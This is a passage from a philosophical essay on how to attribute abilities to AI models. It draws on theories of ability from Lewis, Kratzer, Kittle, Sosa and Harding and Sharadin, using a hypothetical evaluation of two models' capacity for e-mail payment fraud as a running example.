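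### What A has and B lacks

The same difficulty arises with models A and B. On this view, neither can commit payment fraud by e-mail from the chat window, any more than a pocket calculator can. If the company says that its chat model can't commit this fraud, it is telling the truth. But an engineer who is about to connect one of the models to an e-mail account needs to know that A is far more likely than B to complete the fraud once connected. Someone who holds this view must describe that difference without saying that A already has the capability.

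A defender of this view could say that A *would become* capable if it had an account. B might also become capable after enough retraining, so the defender must add that nothing else about the model changes. This claim is very close to Fara's formula, with the e-mail account as part of the circumstances. The two views would then agree about the fact but not about whether to call it an ability.

We could instead say that A has the *know-how* or the *skill*. The encyclopedia entry discusses a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope but arguably still knows how to ski and can teach others. His case differs from the player's because his body has failed, not his equipment, but it suggests that know-how can outlast an ability. "Skill" is a riskier word because some philosophers define a skill as an ability that takes practice to develop and maintain, and by that definition a skilled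 player who is unable to serve is a contradiction. Others define skill as knowledge of certain facts, which avoids the contradiction but requires us to decide whether a language model knows anything.

"Competence" is probably the safest word. The defender can say that a capability consists of competence and means, and that A has the competence while it is in the chat window, whereas B has at most a trace of it. This position is consistent and explains the test results. The defender also accepts most of the rival view by granting that A has something relevant to fraud that doesn't come and go with the e-mail account. The remaining disagreement is over whether restoring the account gives A the capability, as the defender holds, or lets A use a capability it had all along.

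## The view that it depends on which facts are held fixed

Someone who says that A can commit payment fraud in its chat window and someone who says that it can't may both be right, if "can" is relative to a set of facts and they have different facts in mind. David Lewis gave the best-known example in 1976. An ape can't speak Finnish, because its larynx and nervous system don't allow it. Lewis's larynx and nervous system did allow it, so he could speak Finnish relative to the facts about his anatomy. But he had never learned the language, so he couldn't speak it relative to those facts together with the facts about his training.

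According to Lewis, saying that someone can do something means that her doing it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts. Holding more facts fixed can only shorten the list of things she can do, because an act compatible with a set of facts is also compatible with any part of that set.

Lewis used this idea to solve a puzzle about time travel. Tim travels back to 1920 and decides to shoot his grandfather, who lived until 1957. Tim has a good rifle, long practice and a clear shot, so by ordinary standards he can do it. But he can't if we also hold fixed the fact that his grandfather survived. Lewis allowed a speaker to choose either set of facts, as long as she doesn't switch between them in the middle of an argument, which would make the two answers seem to contradict each other.

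The tennis player at home without a racquet is an easier case. Her serving is compatible with the facts about her body and training, but not with those facts plus the lack of a racquet. If the fact that she isn't serving is also held fixed, then she can't serve even on a court, as the Megarians held. Lewis would have rejected that addition. He accused fatalists of a similar trick: they count what a person will do among the facts that determine what she can do, and so conclude that she can't do anything she won't do.

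### One meaning for "can"

The linguist Angelika Kratzer developed this idea, from 1977 onwards, into a general theory of words such as "can" and "must". The theory uses *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things could be. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, explain how it applies to abilities. The context supplies a body of facts, which leaves only the worlds where those facts hold, and a ranking of the worlds that remain. For abilities, the ranking usually favours worlds in which the person has the intrinsic features she actually has. Then:

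*"S can A" is true if and only if S does A in at least one of the best-ranked worlds.*

On this view, "can" always means that an act is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jane, whose bike has been stolen. It is false that she can ride her bike if a friend is wondering how she will get home tonight, but true if he is wondering whom to invite on a cycling holiday.

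The theory also avoids a difficulty for Jaster's success view, because worlds without a racquet don't count against the player. Kratzer's "can" requires only one suitable world. If we leave out the fact that the player has no racquet, some of the worlds we consider contain racquets, and she can serve if she serves in any of them. We therefore don't have to stipulate that she has one in every world.

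One worry in the encyclopedia entry is that a person's abilities don't depend on what interests other people. Jane doesn't gain or lose anything when her friend stops thinking about tonight and starts thinking about the holiday. A defender can agree and reply that Jane has the training and lacks the bike throughout, but the sentence describes a different fact about her when her friend's interest shifts. This reply makes the theory one about the word "can", however, and doesn't settle which of Jane's properties is an ability.

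### Three sets of facts about model A

For model A, the narrowest set of facts contains only its *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to an input. A wider set adds the tools the company has installed, and a still wider one adds the permissions it has granted. To separate tools from permissions, suppose the company now installs an e-mail program that can read, draft and send messages, but permits A only to read and draft them. It doesn't install any banking software.

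| | Weights alone | Weights and installed tools | Weights, tools and permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A can draft a fraudulent e-mail" | True | True | True |
| "A can complete payment fraud by e-mail" | True | True | False |
| "A can make a bank transfer" | True | False | False |

The original chat window had no e-mail program, so the sentence about payment fraud would be false there if the facts held fixed included the installed tools.

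Each of these columns is a consistent way to talk, but as Lewis warned, switching between them is dangerous. Suppose a manager hears that A can't complete payment fraud, which is true given its permissions, and concludes that it would be safe to let A send e-mail. Whether it would be safe depends on what A can do without the restriction in its permissions, and given only its weights and tools, A can complete the fraud.

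However, the table would be exactly the same for model B. B completed 2 requests out of 100 when it had an account, so its weights are compatible with completing one, and one suitable world is enough. Even an untrained model would count as having the ability. A language model's weights give each possible next word a probability that is practically never zero, so they don't rule out a flawless fraudulent e-mail, however improbable each word is. Requiring only one suitable world therefore makes it as easy to ignore a missing competence as a missing racquet.

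### Why compatibility is too weak

Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, argues that even Lewis's own examples fail if "compatible" means only "logically compatible". It is not contradictory for a man who never learned Finnish to speak it, or for an ape to do so. Garrett adds that the man's speaking Finnish is compatible with the fact that Trump is President, so relative to that fact he can speak Finnish, which is absurd. Lewis's defenders could add the laws of nature to every set of facts held fixed and require the other facts to bear on the act. These changes would handle the Trump and ape examples but not cases of luck.

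Anthony Kenny's 1975 objection, retold in the encyclopedia entry, concerns luck. A hopeless darts player hits the bull once in his life and can't repeat it. Whatever actually happens is compatible with all the facts, so on the compatibility view he was able to hit the bull. Kenny denied that the player had the ability. The player was able to hit it in the thin sense in which someone is able to roll a six, but being picked for a darts team requires ability in a stronger sense.

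Kratzer's ranking could exclude flukes by putting normal worlds first. Mandelkern and colleagues test this idea on Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard but announces that she can hit the bullseye on her next throw. Excluding abnormal worlds might make her claim false. But Susie speaks English, so she can also say "The world is everything that is the case", which would be at least as abnormal for a small child. Excluding abnormal worlds would therefore also imply that she can't say this sentence, though she plainly can.

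Kenny's other case is harder to answer. He says that, given a pack of cards, he could pick out a card that was red or black on request, but could not pick out a red one on request, or a black one. If being able to do something just means doing it in at least one suitable world, then there is a suitable world in which he picks a card that is red or black. If the card in that world is red, he is able to pick a red card, and if it is black, he is able to pick a black one. So he must have one of the two abilities he said he lacked. This inference is valid even in the weakest standard logic of possibility, so moving to a weaker standard logic doesn't help.

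Mark Brown's solution was to replace single worlds with sets of worlds. Roughly, a person is able to do something if there is a set of worlds open to her in *all* of which she does it. Kenny has such a set for "red or black", since every card is one or the other, but not for "red". This also helps with the darts player, who has one good throw among many bad ones. But requiring success in every world of a set amounts to requiring reliability, which brings the theory much closer to Jaster's.

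### Something that would work if she tried it

Mandelkern and colleagues also think that compatibility is too weak, because someone who says "I can do it" is offering a kind of guarantee. They go back to the simple conditional analysis, on which a person can do what she would do if she tried, but they allow what she tries to differ from what she can do. This is their *act conditional analysis*:

*S can A if and only if there is some practically available action B such that S would A if S tried to B.*

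In their version of Austin's golf case, a skilled golfer aims to the left of a tree, and a freak gust blows the ball off course. He would have made the shot if he had aimed to the right, so he could have tried something that would have worked. Susie has no such option, because no particular throw she could attempt would definitely hit the bullseye.

An action is practically available to a person, roughly, if she could reasonably decide on it as a way of reaching the goal, which requires her to know that it is a way. Suppose Lizzie faces a hundred buttons and may press only one. The seventh wins a prize, but she doesn't know that. She can press any of the buttons, yet it would be odd to say that she is able to win, because pressing the seventh isn't available to her *as a way of winning*. A bystander who knows which button wins might still say, truly, that she can win and only has to press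 the seventh. Mandelkern and colleagues explain the difference by varying the description of Lizzie's situation, which may include only what she knows or all the relevant facts, so whether she "can" win still depends on which facts are chosen.

They address missing means in their account of general ability. George has the general ability to make great ratatouille only if, in enough normal situations, some action available to him would result in great ratatouille. A situation counts as normal only if he has the ingredients and tools. So the player at home can't serve now, because nothing she could try there would result in a serve, but she can serve in general, because the normal situations for serving include a racquet.

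In *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, Kittle (2023) argues that the theory fails for the same reason as its predecessors. It was supposed to count Lehrer's man, who can't touch the red sugar balls, as unable to take one because he couldn't reasonably decide to. But if he doesn't know about his aversion, he could reasonably decide to take one and still be unable to bring himself to try. The theory then wrongly implies that he is able to take one.

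This case illustrates a more general objection. In analyses of this kind, trying is just acting, under a description that leaves success open, rather than a special event that comes before the action. So asking what someone is able to try is another way of asking what she is able to do. If "practically available" doesn't settle that question, there will be more counterexamples like the phobic man. If it does, Kittle argues, it explains ability without the conditional.

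Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, make a similar but narrower complaint. They argue that the theory takes for granted the ability to perform *basic actions*, such as raising an arm, which people do without doing anything else first. This is acceptable in a theory of what "can" means, but circular in a theory meant to explain what abilities are. The circularity matters little in the case of the missing racquet, since nobody doubts that the player can swing her arm.

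Kittle's objection to "normal situations" is more serious. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while she listens to heavy metal, and Marty only while he listens to classical music. At a heavy metal concert, friends who want to see a party trick can truly say that Mary can do it and Marty can't. If they are planning for tomorrow's classical concert, they should say the opposite. There are no normal conditions for memorising cards, and Kittle concludes that the speakers' intentions determine which conditions count. Sometimes speakers even intend abnormal conditions, as when an officer asks whether a bridge will hold soldiers marching in step. Similarly, a tester can sensibly ask what a chat model would do with an e-mail account, even though having one would be abnormal for that model.

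Kittle also points out that many things are able to do something but can't try to do anything. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that, for a lift that is able to carry three thousand pounds, the person who loads it and presses the button does the trying. This won't work for an asteroid that is able to cause a mass extinction, because there may be nothing anyone could try that would make it cause one.

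### A causal alternative

Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, doesn't use the notion of trying. He keeps Kratzer's theory but adds a *presupposition*, a condition that has to hold for a sentence to be either true or false. "Ben has stopped smoking", for example, presupposes that Ben used to smoke. In Santorio's theory, "S is able to A" presupposes that in every world under consideration, either S doesn't A or some state of S is causally sufficient for A, given the background circumstances.

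He illustrates this with Ava, an expert darts player. Let *I* be 1 if she intends to throw and 0 if she doesn't. In the same way, *M* records whether she makes the correct movement, *C* whether the circumstances are favourable (no gusts, nobody pushing her), and *T* whether she hits the target. Two equations connect them:

*M = I*

*T = min(C, M)*

The second equation means that *T* is 1 only if *C* and *M* are both 1. If we hold *C* at 1, Ava's intention produces the movement, which produces the hit. Her intention is therefore sufficient for hitting the target in favourable circumstances. A novice's movement depends on luck as well as on his intention, so his intention isn't sufficient.

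Kenny's cases no longer pose a problem. The hopeless darts player might hit the bull, but no state of his would be sufficient for hitting it, so it isn't true that he is able to. It also isn't true that he is unable to, since he might get lucky. People do hesitate to say either thing before a throw. Similarly, a person with a pack of cards can be in a state sufficient for picking a card that is red or black, but not in one sufficient for picking a red card.

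The theory requires only a state and an effect, so it also covers steel that is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons. It is attractive for language models because nobody has to decide whether a model tries. It may also distinguish A from B, because A's response to the instruction contributes far more to A's success than B's response does to B's.

But causal sufficiency is all or nothing, and A failed 20 times out of 100 with the same account and instructions. If those failures came from randomness in A's choice of words rather than changes in its surroundings, then A's state wasn't sufficient for success even in favourable circumstances. A theory for language models would probably have to replace sufficiency with a high probability of success.

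Santorio focuses on specific abilities, such as hitting the target on this throw. If we hold fixed that A has no e-mail account, then A doesn't complete the fraud in any world under consideration, and the theory implies that it isn't able to. To attribute the general ability to A, we would have to include an e-mail account that it doesn't have in the background circumstances. The causal equations don't determine whether we should do that.

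### Choosing the facts

Garrett quotes a complaint by the philosopher James Van Cleve that involves a man threatened by a crocodile. If no set of facts is better than any other, the man can escape relative to some facts and can't relative to others, and there is no further answer to whether he can escape.

Lewis later sketched a theory that seems to give a single answer. According to Kearl and Wallace, he proposed in posthumously published notes that a person is able to do something if some basic action would amount to doing it and there is no obstacle to that basic action. In her kitchen, the tennis player faces no obstacle to moving her arm however she likes, but none of those movements would amount to a serve, so on this theory she is unable to serve. Someone who wants to credit her with the general ability would ask instead whether one of those movements would amount to a serve *on a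 court*, and would then have to justify imagining the court.

A better answer to Van Cleve is that the decision the man faces makes some facts relevant. He has a few seconds, so a boat a mile away is no use to him, and he should hold fixed whatever he can't change in that time, including how fast he can run and how far away the nearest tree is.

The same reasoning applies to model A. An engineer deciding whether to let A send e-mail should not hold fixed its current lack of permission, because her decision may change that. A customer who wants to know whether A could defraud his firm this afternoon can hold the lack of permission fixed, provided nobody will change it before the evening.

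The view removes the apparent contradiction between "A can" and "A can't", but mostly shifts the dispute to which facts to hold fixed. Two people could agree on what "can" means and on every entry in the table, yet still disagree about whether A can commit payment fraud, because one expects A's permissions to stay the same and the other expects someone to change them.

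## Which missing conditions count against an ability

There must be a limit on which missing conditions we may imagine adding when we ask what someone can do. It is sensible to ask what model A would do with an e-mail account, or how a player at home would serve on a court. But most adults would speak Finnish after enough lessons, so if we may add the lessons, most adults can already speak Finnish. Likewise, a man with a bad back can lift a piano if we may add a stronger back. The *triviality problem* is that if we may add whatever is missing, everyone can do everything, and saying that a person is able tells us nothing about her.

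We could avoid the problem by adding none of the missing conditions, but then we would have to say that the player at home without her racquet can't serve. Anyone who thinks she can serve, but that a man who never learned Finnish can't speak it, needs to explain why we should add the racquet but not the lessons.

### The hobbled champion

Kittle defines every general ability partly by a set of hypothetical circumstances. A person has the ability if she would succeed in enough of those circumstances, whether or not she is in them now. Kittle puts no restriction on the set, and a referee for the journal objected that a bad tennis player would then have the ability to beat a grand slam champion, if the circumstances in the definition were ones where the champion was anaesthetised, hobbled and seriously ill.

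Kittle accepts this and denies that it is absurd. He argues that the ability to beat a champion in that condition is real but different from the ability to beat a champion. In his example of how this ability could be useful, a man with a grudge plans to kidnap a champion and watch her lose. The man has never played tennis, so he can't beat her himself even when she is hobbled, and he has to find a mediocre player who can. This difference between the player and the kidnapper matters to the plan and exists before the kidnapping.

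In his more ordinary example, Jacob has to move some heavy boxes down a wide, straight road on a Sunday, with good weather and no traffic. Dan, a nervous learner who can drive only in those conditions, can truthfully offer to help, but Mieko, who has never sat in a car, can't.

According to Kittle's reply, beating a hobbled champion doesn't show that someone can beat a healthy one. Similarly, a man who never studied Finnish may have the ability to speak it *after lessons*, which an ape lacks, without having the ability to speak it. But people seldom state the conditions when they say what someone can do. We can say "she can serve" of a player who has no racquet, but not "he can speak Finnish" of a man who has had no lessons, and Kittle's reply doesn't explain the difference. Anyone describing what AI models can do must also decide which conditions count, in order to exclude contrived ones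 such as a prompt that contains the finished answer.

### Two kinds of generality

Kittle's examples also show that "general" has two meanings. In the sense used so far, a person can have a general ability without an opportunity to exercise it. In the other sense, an ability is general because it covers a wide range of circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls abilities that cover a wide range *global* and those that cover a narrow range *local*. Kittle calls local abilities "specific", a word most philosophers use for abilities a person is in a position to exercise now.

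The two kinds of generality vary independently. Marvin can memorise a pack of cards only to one particular song, so his ability is very local. Margot can do it to any music, so hers is more global. In a silent room, both keep their abilities but have no opportunity to use them. When somebody plays Marvin's song, both can memorise the pack there and then, but his ability is as local as before.

Cyr and Swenson say that a person has a general ability only if she would succeed in a wide range of circumstances. Kittle criticises this definition. It implies that Dan, who can drive in very few circumstances, lacks the general ability to drive, but he still has it while he is sitting at home.

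Taking away a player's racquet removes an opportunity to play but doesn't change the range of the player's ability. Likewise, model A's capability for payment fraud doesn't become more local when the company removes A's e-mail account. The capability would be local if, for example, A could carry out the fraud only in English or only with one e-mail program. In the second case, it would be local even while A had that program open.

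Adding a condition to the definition of an ability makes the ability more local. As Kittle points out, we can always find an ability that a person has by counting only the circumstances in which she succeeds. Inferring a more global ability from a local one is riskier. Suppose that 100 equally weighted situations involve a wide, straight road, and that 20 of them also have good weather and no traffic. Dan drives safely in 18 of those 20 but in only 8 of the other 80. If an ability requires success at least half the time, Dan has the local ability, because he succeeds in 90% of the 20 situations, but lacks the more global one, because he succeeds in only 26% of all 100.

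The triviality problem arises when someone defines an ability under conditions so specific that success is guaranteed, then leaves those conditions out of the description. Describing the ability to serve in tennis without mentioning a racquet seems harmless by comparison, because every serve involves one.

### Conditions that nobody can do without

That suggests an argument for adding only the minimal preconditions of an act. A skill is what separates people who do something well from people who do it badly or not at all. Neither a champion nor a beginner can serve without a ball, so lacking one doesn't separate them. Having a ball therefore isn't part of the skill, and a champion who loses her ball is as skilled as before.

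This is a good argument about tennis, but it relies on identifying the skill before we say which conditions are minimal preconditions. Nobody speaks Finnish without having learned it, but having learned Finnish is the relevant skill, so the words "however skilled" in the definition of a minimal precondition exclude it.

The argument also draws a conclusion about ability from a claim about skill, and the two differ. Kittle mentions someone who can reliably change a tyre, but only because he keeps trying until he succeeds on the second or third attempt. He is able to change a tyre but isn't skilled at it. A condition can also be necessary for an ability without being part of the skill. A heartbeat is no part of the skill of serving, but a dead champion isn't able to serve in any sense. A defender can answer that death also destroys the champion's training, whereas losing a ball doesn't. That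 seems right, but it changes the question to whether the skill survives the loss.

The argument is weakest where access determines who can do something. Nobody can buy a house without money or credit, and almost anyone who has the money can sign the papers, so the money separates people who can buy a house from people who can't. Likewise, an employee with a key can get into her office at night and a passer-by without one can't, although neither is better at turning a key.

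Money is part of the ability to buy a house, although one could say that it only provides an opportunity. That ability can last for decades, and a rich woman still has it on a Sunday when every estate agent is closed, much as Mele can golf while he is in his office. That day she lacks the opportunity to use it. Her money is outside her body, but an ability can depend on something external, just as the power of McKitrick's key depends on a lock.

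The argument from minimal preconditions works best when success depends mainly on skill and the means are easy to get. If the act requires no skill and few people have the means, the ability consists almost entirely of having the means. Suppose a firm runs two identical copies of a model and gives only one of them the password to its bank account. A security team that asks which copy can move the firm's money wants to know which one has the password, since the copies have no internal differences.

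### Seat, shape and situation

In *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, the philosopher Ernest Sosa (2015) says that a *complete competence* consists of a person's skill (which he also calls the competence's *seat*), her shape and her situation. Carter, in *Virtue Epistemology, Enhancement and Control*, quotes his example of driving. The seat of a driver's competence is in her brain, nervous system and body, and she keeps it while she is asleep or drunk. Being in the right shape requires her to be awake, sober and alert, and being in the right situation requires a suitable road surface and enough light. For an archer, according to *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016), tiredness is a matter of shape, and the distance to the target is a matter of situation.

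We test whether someone has the seat by asking whether she would drive reliably enough if she were in the right shape and situation. The test therefore lets us imagine that a missing shape or situation is present, but not a missing seat. This gives the answers we want about tennis and Finnish, because the player at home has the seat and the shape and lacks only the situation, while the untaught man lacks the seat and would need Finnish lessons to get it.

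Sosa also holds that only some combinations of shape and situation matter, and that a community selects them according to what it values. A review of his textbook *Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his claim that not every disposition to succeed is a competence. Nobody assesses drivers by how they would do under water after a gallon of wine, because nobody cares about driving in that state. If someone could drive drunk under water, Kittle would accept that as a peculiar ability, but Sosa wouldn't count it as a competence.

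What people value is an awkward guide to which conditions matter for an ability to do harm, since a fraudster cares about conditions that nobody else does. Sosa allows for conditions that are "of special interest" as well as those in which people prize success, and these would presumably include the conditions that a fraudster could arrange. But if a condition counts whenever it interests someone, the standard excludes very little.

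The boundary between seat and shape is also unclear. A pianist with broken fingers is presumably in bad shape. If she loses her hands, she may have lost part of the seat, since Sosa places the seat partly in the body. But Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, describes shape as a person's overall intrinsic state, which includes lacking hands. When we judge whether she still has the ability to play, we may suppose that missing shape is restored, but not a missing seat. The answer therefore depends on a classification that Sosa's scheme doesn't provide.

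### Four criteria

We could separate the conditions we may add from those we may not in at least four ways. We could refuse to add anything *internal* to the bearer of the ability, anything *hard to supply*, anything the bearer would have to *learn*, or anything that would itself do *most of the task*. In the table, "able" means that the bearer has the general ability by the given criterion, despite what is missing. A is the model without an e-mail account.

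| Case | Internal? | Hard to supply? | Requires learning? | Does most of the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis player without a racquet | Able | Able if there is a shop nearby | Able | Able |
| Swimmer without water | Able | Able if there is a pool nearby | Able | Able |
| Pianist who has lost her hands | Unable | Unable | Able, at least at first | Able, at least at first |
| Retired ski instructor | Unable | Unable | Able | Able |
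| Person never taught Finnish | Unable | Unable | Unable | Unable |
| Model without an e-mail account | Able | Able | Able | Able |
| Model that needs a search tool for the facts | Able | Able | Unclear | Depends on the task |
| Model that needs further training | Unable | Depends on the cost | Unable | Depends on the training |

On another criterion, a missing condition counts against an ability only if it is internal to the person. Kittle relies on this criterion when he explains what a general ability is, since he holds fixed the intrinsic properties behind the ability and varies only the circumstances. It explains why, when we ask whether someone can play tennis, we may imagine her with a racquet but not with lessons she never had. However, it brings back the triviality problem. Suppose someone who knows no Finnish wears an earpiece through which a Finn dictates every syllable. The earpiece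 and the Finn are external to her, so the criterion lets us add them, and anyone who can repeat sounds then counts as able to speak Finnish.

The criterion also distinguishes between people who seem equally able. Suppose one woman has memorised the combination of a safe and another has it on a card in her pocket. Both can open the safe, but only the first has the combination inside her. If the first forgets the number and the second leaves her card at home, it would be strange to say that only the first has lost a general ability.

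Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that a master pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play, although she is unable to, so knowing how isn't the same as being able. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replies that there are two ways to be unable to play. A person may never have learned, or may have the ability but lack something needed to exercise it, such as a piano. He thinks we treat the loss of her arms like the loss of her piano. If so, a person can keep an ability even after losing a part of the body needed to exercise it.

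Noë adds that it is much less plausible that the pianist still has the ability years after the accident. Amputation leads the brain areas that served the hands to reorganise, which may destroy whatever made her able to play. He treats a ski jumper who has grown too old to jump like the pianist just after her accident. The ski jumper has the ability but can't exercise it with her "rickety old body".

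**How easily someone could supply what is missing** is a poor criterion of ability because it mostly measures the surroundings, though it matters a great deal for predicting what will happen in the short term. A swimmer in the desert may be as good as one on the coast, but on this criterion she would lack the ability to swim until someone dug a pool. Some missing things that ought to count against an ability are also easy to supply. The earpiece is cheap, and a short round of further training may cost a company less than a racquet costs a player.

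On another criterion, a missing condition counts against an ability only if the person would have to learn something to make up for it. Aristotle's builder can start work again without lessons, and the criterion treats bodily conditions the same way. If the ski instructor got back the knees she had at twenty, she could ski the same day, so she counts as able. But people can be unable to do something for other reasons. The man with a bad back needs a stronger back, and a child who can't reach a shelf needs to grow. Neither has anything to learn, so the criterion wrongly counts both as able.

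Some learning also seems too slight to matter. A woman who hears the combination of a safe has learned something, but what she gained is more like a key than a skill. A model with a search tool may find a fact, use it in one answer and retain nothing when the conversation ends. It is hard to say whether this is learning, but what the model can do seems to be the same either way.

Sosa's remarks on doping suggest that whether a missing condition counts against an ability depends on **how much it would contribute to success** if it were supplied. He says the cyclist Lance Armstrong's disposition to succeed was no longer a competence once drugs had enhanced it. Carter worries about extending this to thinking. Modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, improves attention in healthy people, and it would be odd if nothing they worked out while taking it counted as knowledge. But if we ignore where a competence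 comes from, we will credit people with successes in which "the enhancement seems to be doing all the work".

Carter imagines a benevolent demon that causes someone to believe a truth. However much we vary the person's own capacities, she ends up with the same true belief, so she deserves no credit for it. This suggests that we can measure how much a result depends on the person, rather than on something added from outside, by keeping the addition the same and varying the person's capacities.

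With only an e-mail account, A completed 78 more requests out of 100 than B. Suppose both models are now given the finished messages and sending instructions with which B completed 70, and A completes 84. The gap shrinks to 14 because the finished messages replace most of the work A had been doing itself.

To judge how much of a capability comes from an added thing, we have to compare its effect on different bearers, not just measure how much it improves one bearer's results. A racquet takes a trained player from 0% to 90% but does very little for a novice. Similarly, the account's taking A from 0% to 80% does not show that the account is the source of the whole capability.

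The measure gives sensible answers in most of the other cases. Most people have hands and can't play the piano, so the pianist contributes something that new hands wouldn't supply. Anyone who can repeat sounds can speak Finnish with the earpiece, so the earpiece supplies nearly everything needed. The same is true of the office key, which is why lacking it counts against the ability to get in. The mediocre player would beat the hobbled champion and the kidnapper wouldn't, so the player's own tennis skill would contribute to the win, as Kittle thought.

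Whether a missing search tool counts against a model's ability depends on what a weaker model could do with the same tool. A weaker model with the tool will name a country's capital almost as well, so the tool supplies most of what that task requires. But it may fail to find the mistake in an argument spread over twenty documents, even when given all of them. Similarly, if a few training examples are enough for one model and useless to another, the first must already have had much of what the task requires.

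This criterion's result depends on which bearers we compare, since a cyclist contributes a lot compared with people who never learned to ride but nothing compared with other cyclists. A backup can also hide what a bearer contributes. Carter considers a demon that would step in only if a person were about to get the answer wrong. She would then succeed whatever her capacities were, so the comparison would miss her contribution even when she answered without the demon's help. We should therefore compare how bearers perform without the backup. This is still the best of the four criteria because only it gives a plausible answer about both the earpiece and the pianist, though it doesn't give a sharp line, since contributions vary by degree.

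### Writing, sending and obtaining

What counts as missing also depends on the act. The tennis player in her kitchen has everything she needs to swing her arm, but not to serve. "Payment fraud by e-mail" covers several acts, including writing the message, sending it and obtaining the money.

Goldman (1976), in *A theory of human action* (first published in 1970), explains how such acts are related. Some acts, such as moving a finger, are basic, and in the right circumstances they *generate* further acts. A man may flip a switch by moving his finger, and turn on a light by flipping the switch. *Ways and Means*, which criticises Goldman's account, reports his definition of a basic act as one that doesn't depend on knowing how one act generates another.

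Goldman distinguishes four types of generation. In causal generation, the further act involves an effect, as when flipping the switch generates turning on the light. In conventional generation, a rule connects the two, as when a driver signals a turn by putting her arm out of the window. In simple generation, the circumstances are enough, as when a woman who jumps 1.9 metres thereby outjumps a rival who managed 1.8. In augmentation, the further act is the same act with a detail added, as when saying hello generates saying hello loudly.

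Each type of generation requires something besides the original act, such as working wires, a traffic rule or a rival who jumped less high. So more conditions can be missing for a generated act than for the basic act that generates it. On Goldman's definition, roughly, a person can do something if she can perform a basic act that would generate it in her circumstances. This is close to the theory in Lewis's late notes.

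For a language model, producing text is the nearest thing to a basic act.

| Act | What it requires besides producing text | Model A in its chat window |
|---|---|---|
| Write the message | Nothing | Can do it now |
| Send the message | An e-mail account and a working address | Has only the general capability |
| Obtain the money | Also an employee who pays, money in the firm's account and a bank account to receive it | Has at most the general capability |

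So two people may disagree about whether A is "capable of fraud" because one has the first row in mind and the other has the third. If the act is writing the message, A doesn't need an e-mail account, so lacking one doesn't count against the ability.

Donald Davidson would have counted these three acts as one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, he held that someone who flips a switch, turns on a light and so alerts a burglar performs one action with three descriptions. *Actions and Events* (1975) takes an intermediate position: acts related by causal generation are distinct, but acts related by Goldman's other three types are not. The dispute matters little for abilities. Even if writing and sending were a single action whenever A did both, A could write a message on some other occasion without sending it. Being able to act under one description doesn't guarantee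 being able to act under another. Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling's *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly* makes the related observation that, on Sosa's theory, the assessment of a performance varies greatly with how we describe it.

A bank account to receive the payment is a minimal precondition for obtaining the money, since even the best fraudster couldn't collect a transfer without one. But a good fraudster doesn't need an employee who believes whatever he reads. She can deceive a careful employee, and that is a large part of what makes her good at fraud. So a tester who wants to know whether a model could obtain the money may supply the bank account. If he also supplies an employee who approves every request, the model's success won't show that it could deceive a careful one.

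## Whether a capability belongs to the model or to the model with its tools

We can describe a tester who gives model A an e-mail account as testing A itself, in conditions that let it act, or as building a new system out of A and the account. On the second description, the 80 successes out of 100 belong to the new system, and A alone never had the capability. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), mostly favour the first. They adapt the conditional analysis, on which a person can do what she would do if she tried, to machine learning models. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They don't assume that models are agents, so they have to explain what trying could be for a model.

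### From a capability to a test

An evaluator must first decide what counts as doing the task. Harding and Sharadin call this choosing an *operationalisation construct*, which supplies a set of *queries* and a condition for success on each. If the task is adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as (23, 34), and the model succeeds if its output matches the sum. In their human example, Kevin claims he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Each vase is a query, and he succeeds if his judgement agrees with what the testers already know. A poor choice of queries can spoil the test. Kevin's success with Yuan dynasty vases is evidence that he can judge Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough.

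A model can't process a query directly, so a *prompting strategy* turns the query into an input, for example by inserting two numbers into the question "What is x + y?". A language model's *background conditions* include the prompting strategy, the sampling method, filters and tools. Kevin's include the lighting and whether he may pick up the vase.

The conditions of a test can change its results a great deal. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, how that capacity shows on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands false beliefs because the wording of the question confused her. Similarly, a language model may assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one but be unable to answer in the format the test requires.

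So a model's failure in one set of conditions doesn't show that it lacks the competence. This suggests a simple definition, which Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners assume:

*M can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which M reliably does it.*

The word "reliably" excludes lucky successes, such as a correct answer from UNIFORM, Harding and Sharadin's imaginary program that ignores its input and picks every word at random.

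But reliable success can also be a coincidence. Kevin might have memorised the labels of all the vases in the test, or he might be sorting them by how worn they look. Harding and Sharadin report a similar finding by McCoy and colleagues. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, but much of its success came from three shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When the researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts failed, BERT did much worse.

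Harding and Sharadin therefore add a conditional to the definition:

*M can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across the queries: if M's output is best explained by its being directed at the task, then M succeeds at the task.*

The clause about explanation replaces "if M tries". An output can be directed at a task and still be wrong, as when a model adds 23 and 34 and gets 56.

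### Telling an attempt from a coincidence

An evaluator can test whether an output is directed at a task by changing the input. The output should change if the difference matters to the task and stay the same if it doesn't.

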